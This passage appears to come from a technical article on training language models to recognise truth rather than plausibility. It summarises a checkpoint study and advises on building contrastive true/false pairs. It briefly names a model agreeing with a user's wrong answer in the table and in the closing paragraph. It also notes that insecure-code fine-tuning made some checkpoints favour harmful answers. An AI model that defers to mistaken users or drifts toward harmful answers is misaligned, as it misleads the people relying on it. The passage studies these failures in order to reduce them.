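Most true statements also sound true, so a model can do well for a long time by tracking only how true a statement sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model does this. The prompt gives examples in which sounding true and being true agree, such as the obviously false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to judge surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

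The test used checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining, from two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. The models repeatedly switched between judging what is true and judging what sounds true, instead of improving steadily. The clearest figures come from a related test, in which the answers to the example sums happen to run 1, 2, 3 and the model must do the next sum instead of continuing the series. OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

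Noise is an unlikely cause, since scores on ten ordinary collections stayed stable and one more training step hardly changed the results. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the latest training data determines which one the model uses. Larger models solved the tasks properly more often, but still switched between the two ways on harder tasks.

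These are mostly tests of prompting, and the researchers did not train any checkpoint on true and false pairs. But they found that fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. The same contrastive pairs might also teach truth to one checkpoint and plausibility to another. If so, a result from a single starting model is weaker evidence than it looks.

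### Choosing negatives

A developer can make it harder for a model to succeed without recognising truth by adding pairs in which the features it would probably use instead favour the false text. The true text comes first in each cell of the table.

| Possible substitute for truth | Pair in which it gives the right choice | Pair in which it gives the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Names that go together | Paris is in France / Paris is in Australia | Paris is not in Australia / Paris is not in France |
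| Sounding true | The Renaissance began in Italy / in Japan | Mercury's day is longer than its year / shorter than its year |
| Agreeing with the user, who names a capital for Australia | User says Canberra: "Yes, Canberra" / "No, Sydney" | User says Sydney: "No, Canberra" / "Yes, Sydney" |

If the last two columns had equal numbers of pairs, a model that relied on one of these features would be right only half the time. Swapping names in plain statements mostly produces pairs like those in the middle column. Like balancing HaluEval by length, balancing the columns works only for features the developer has thought of.

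Krestnikov's results suggest choosing common, consistent errors rather than random ones. In the running example, the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.5. A random swap might produce Ballarat, which the model gives a probability of perhaps 0.001. Halving Sydney's probability frees 0.25 for other answers, while halving Ballarat's frees 0.0005. On-policy pairs automatically contain more of the damaging errors, since a model writes its most probable mistakes most often.

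If a developer makes all the negatives in the same way, the model can learn to detect that method instead of falsehood. For example, if every false date is ten years too late, the model can learn to reject that one pattern. Using several unrelated methods to make errors reduces this risk.

The probe studies suggest that training data should cover many subjects and kinds of falsehood, including negated statements, calculations and answers that defer to a mistaken user. Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on the most diverse data possible, but warn that the detectors may still miss a new kind of lie. A developer would therefore need to test the trained model on a kind of falsehood left out of training, and to score it by the total probability it gives to false answers rather than by single comparisons.
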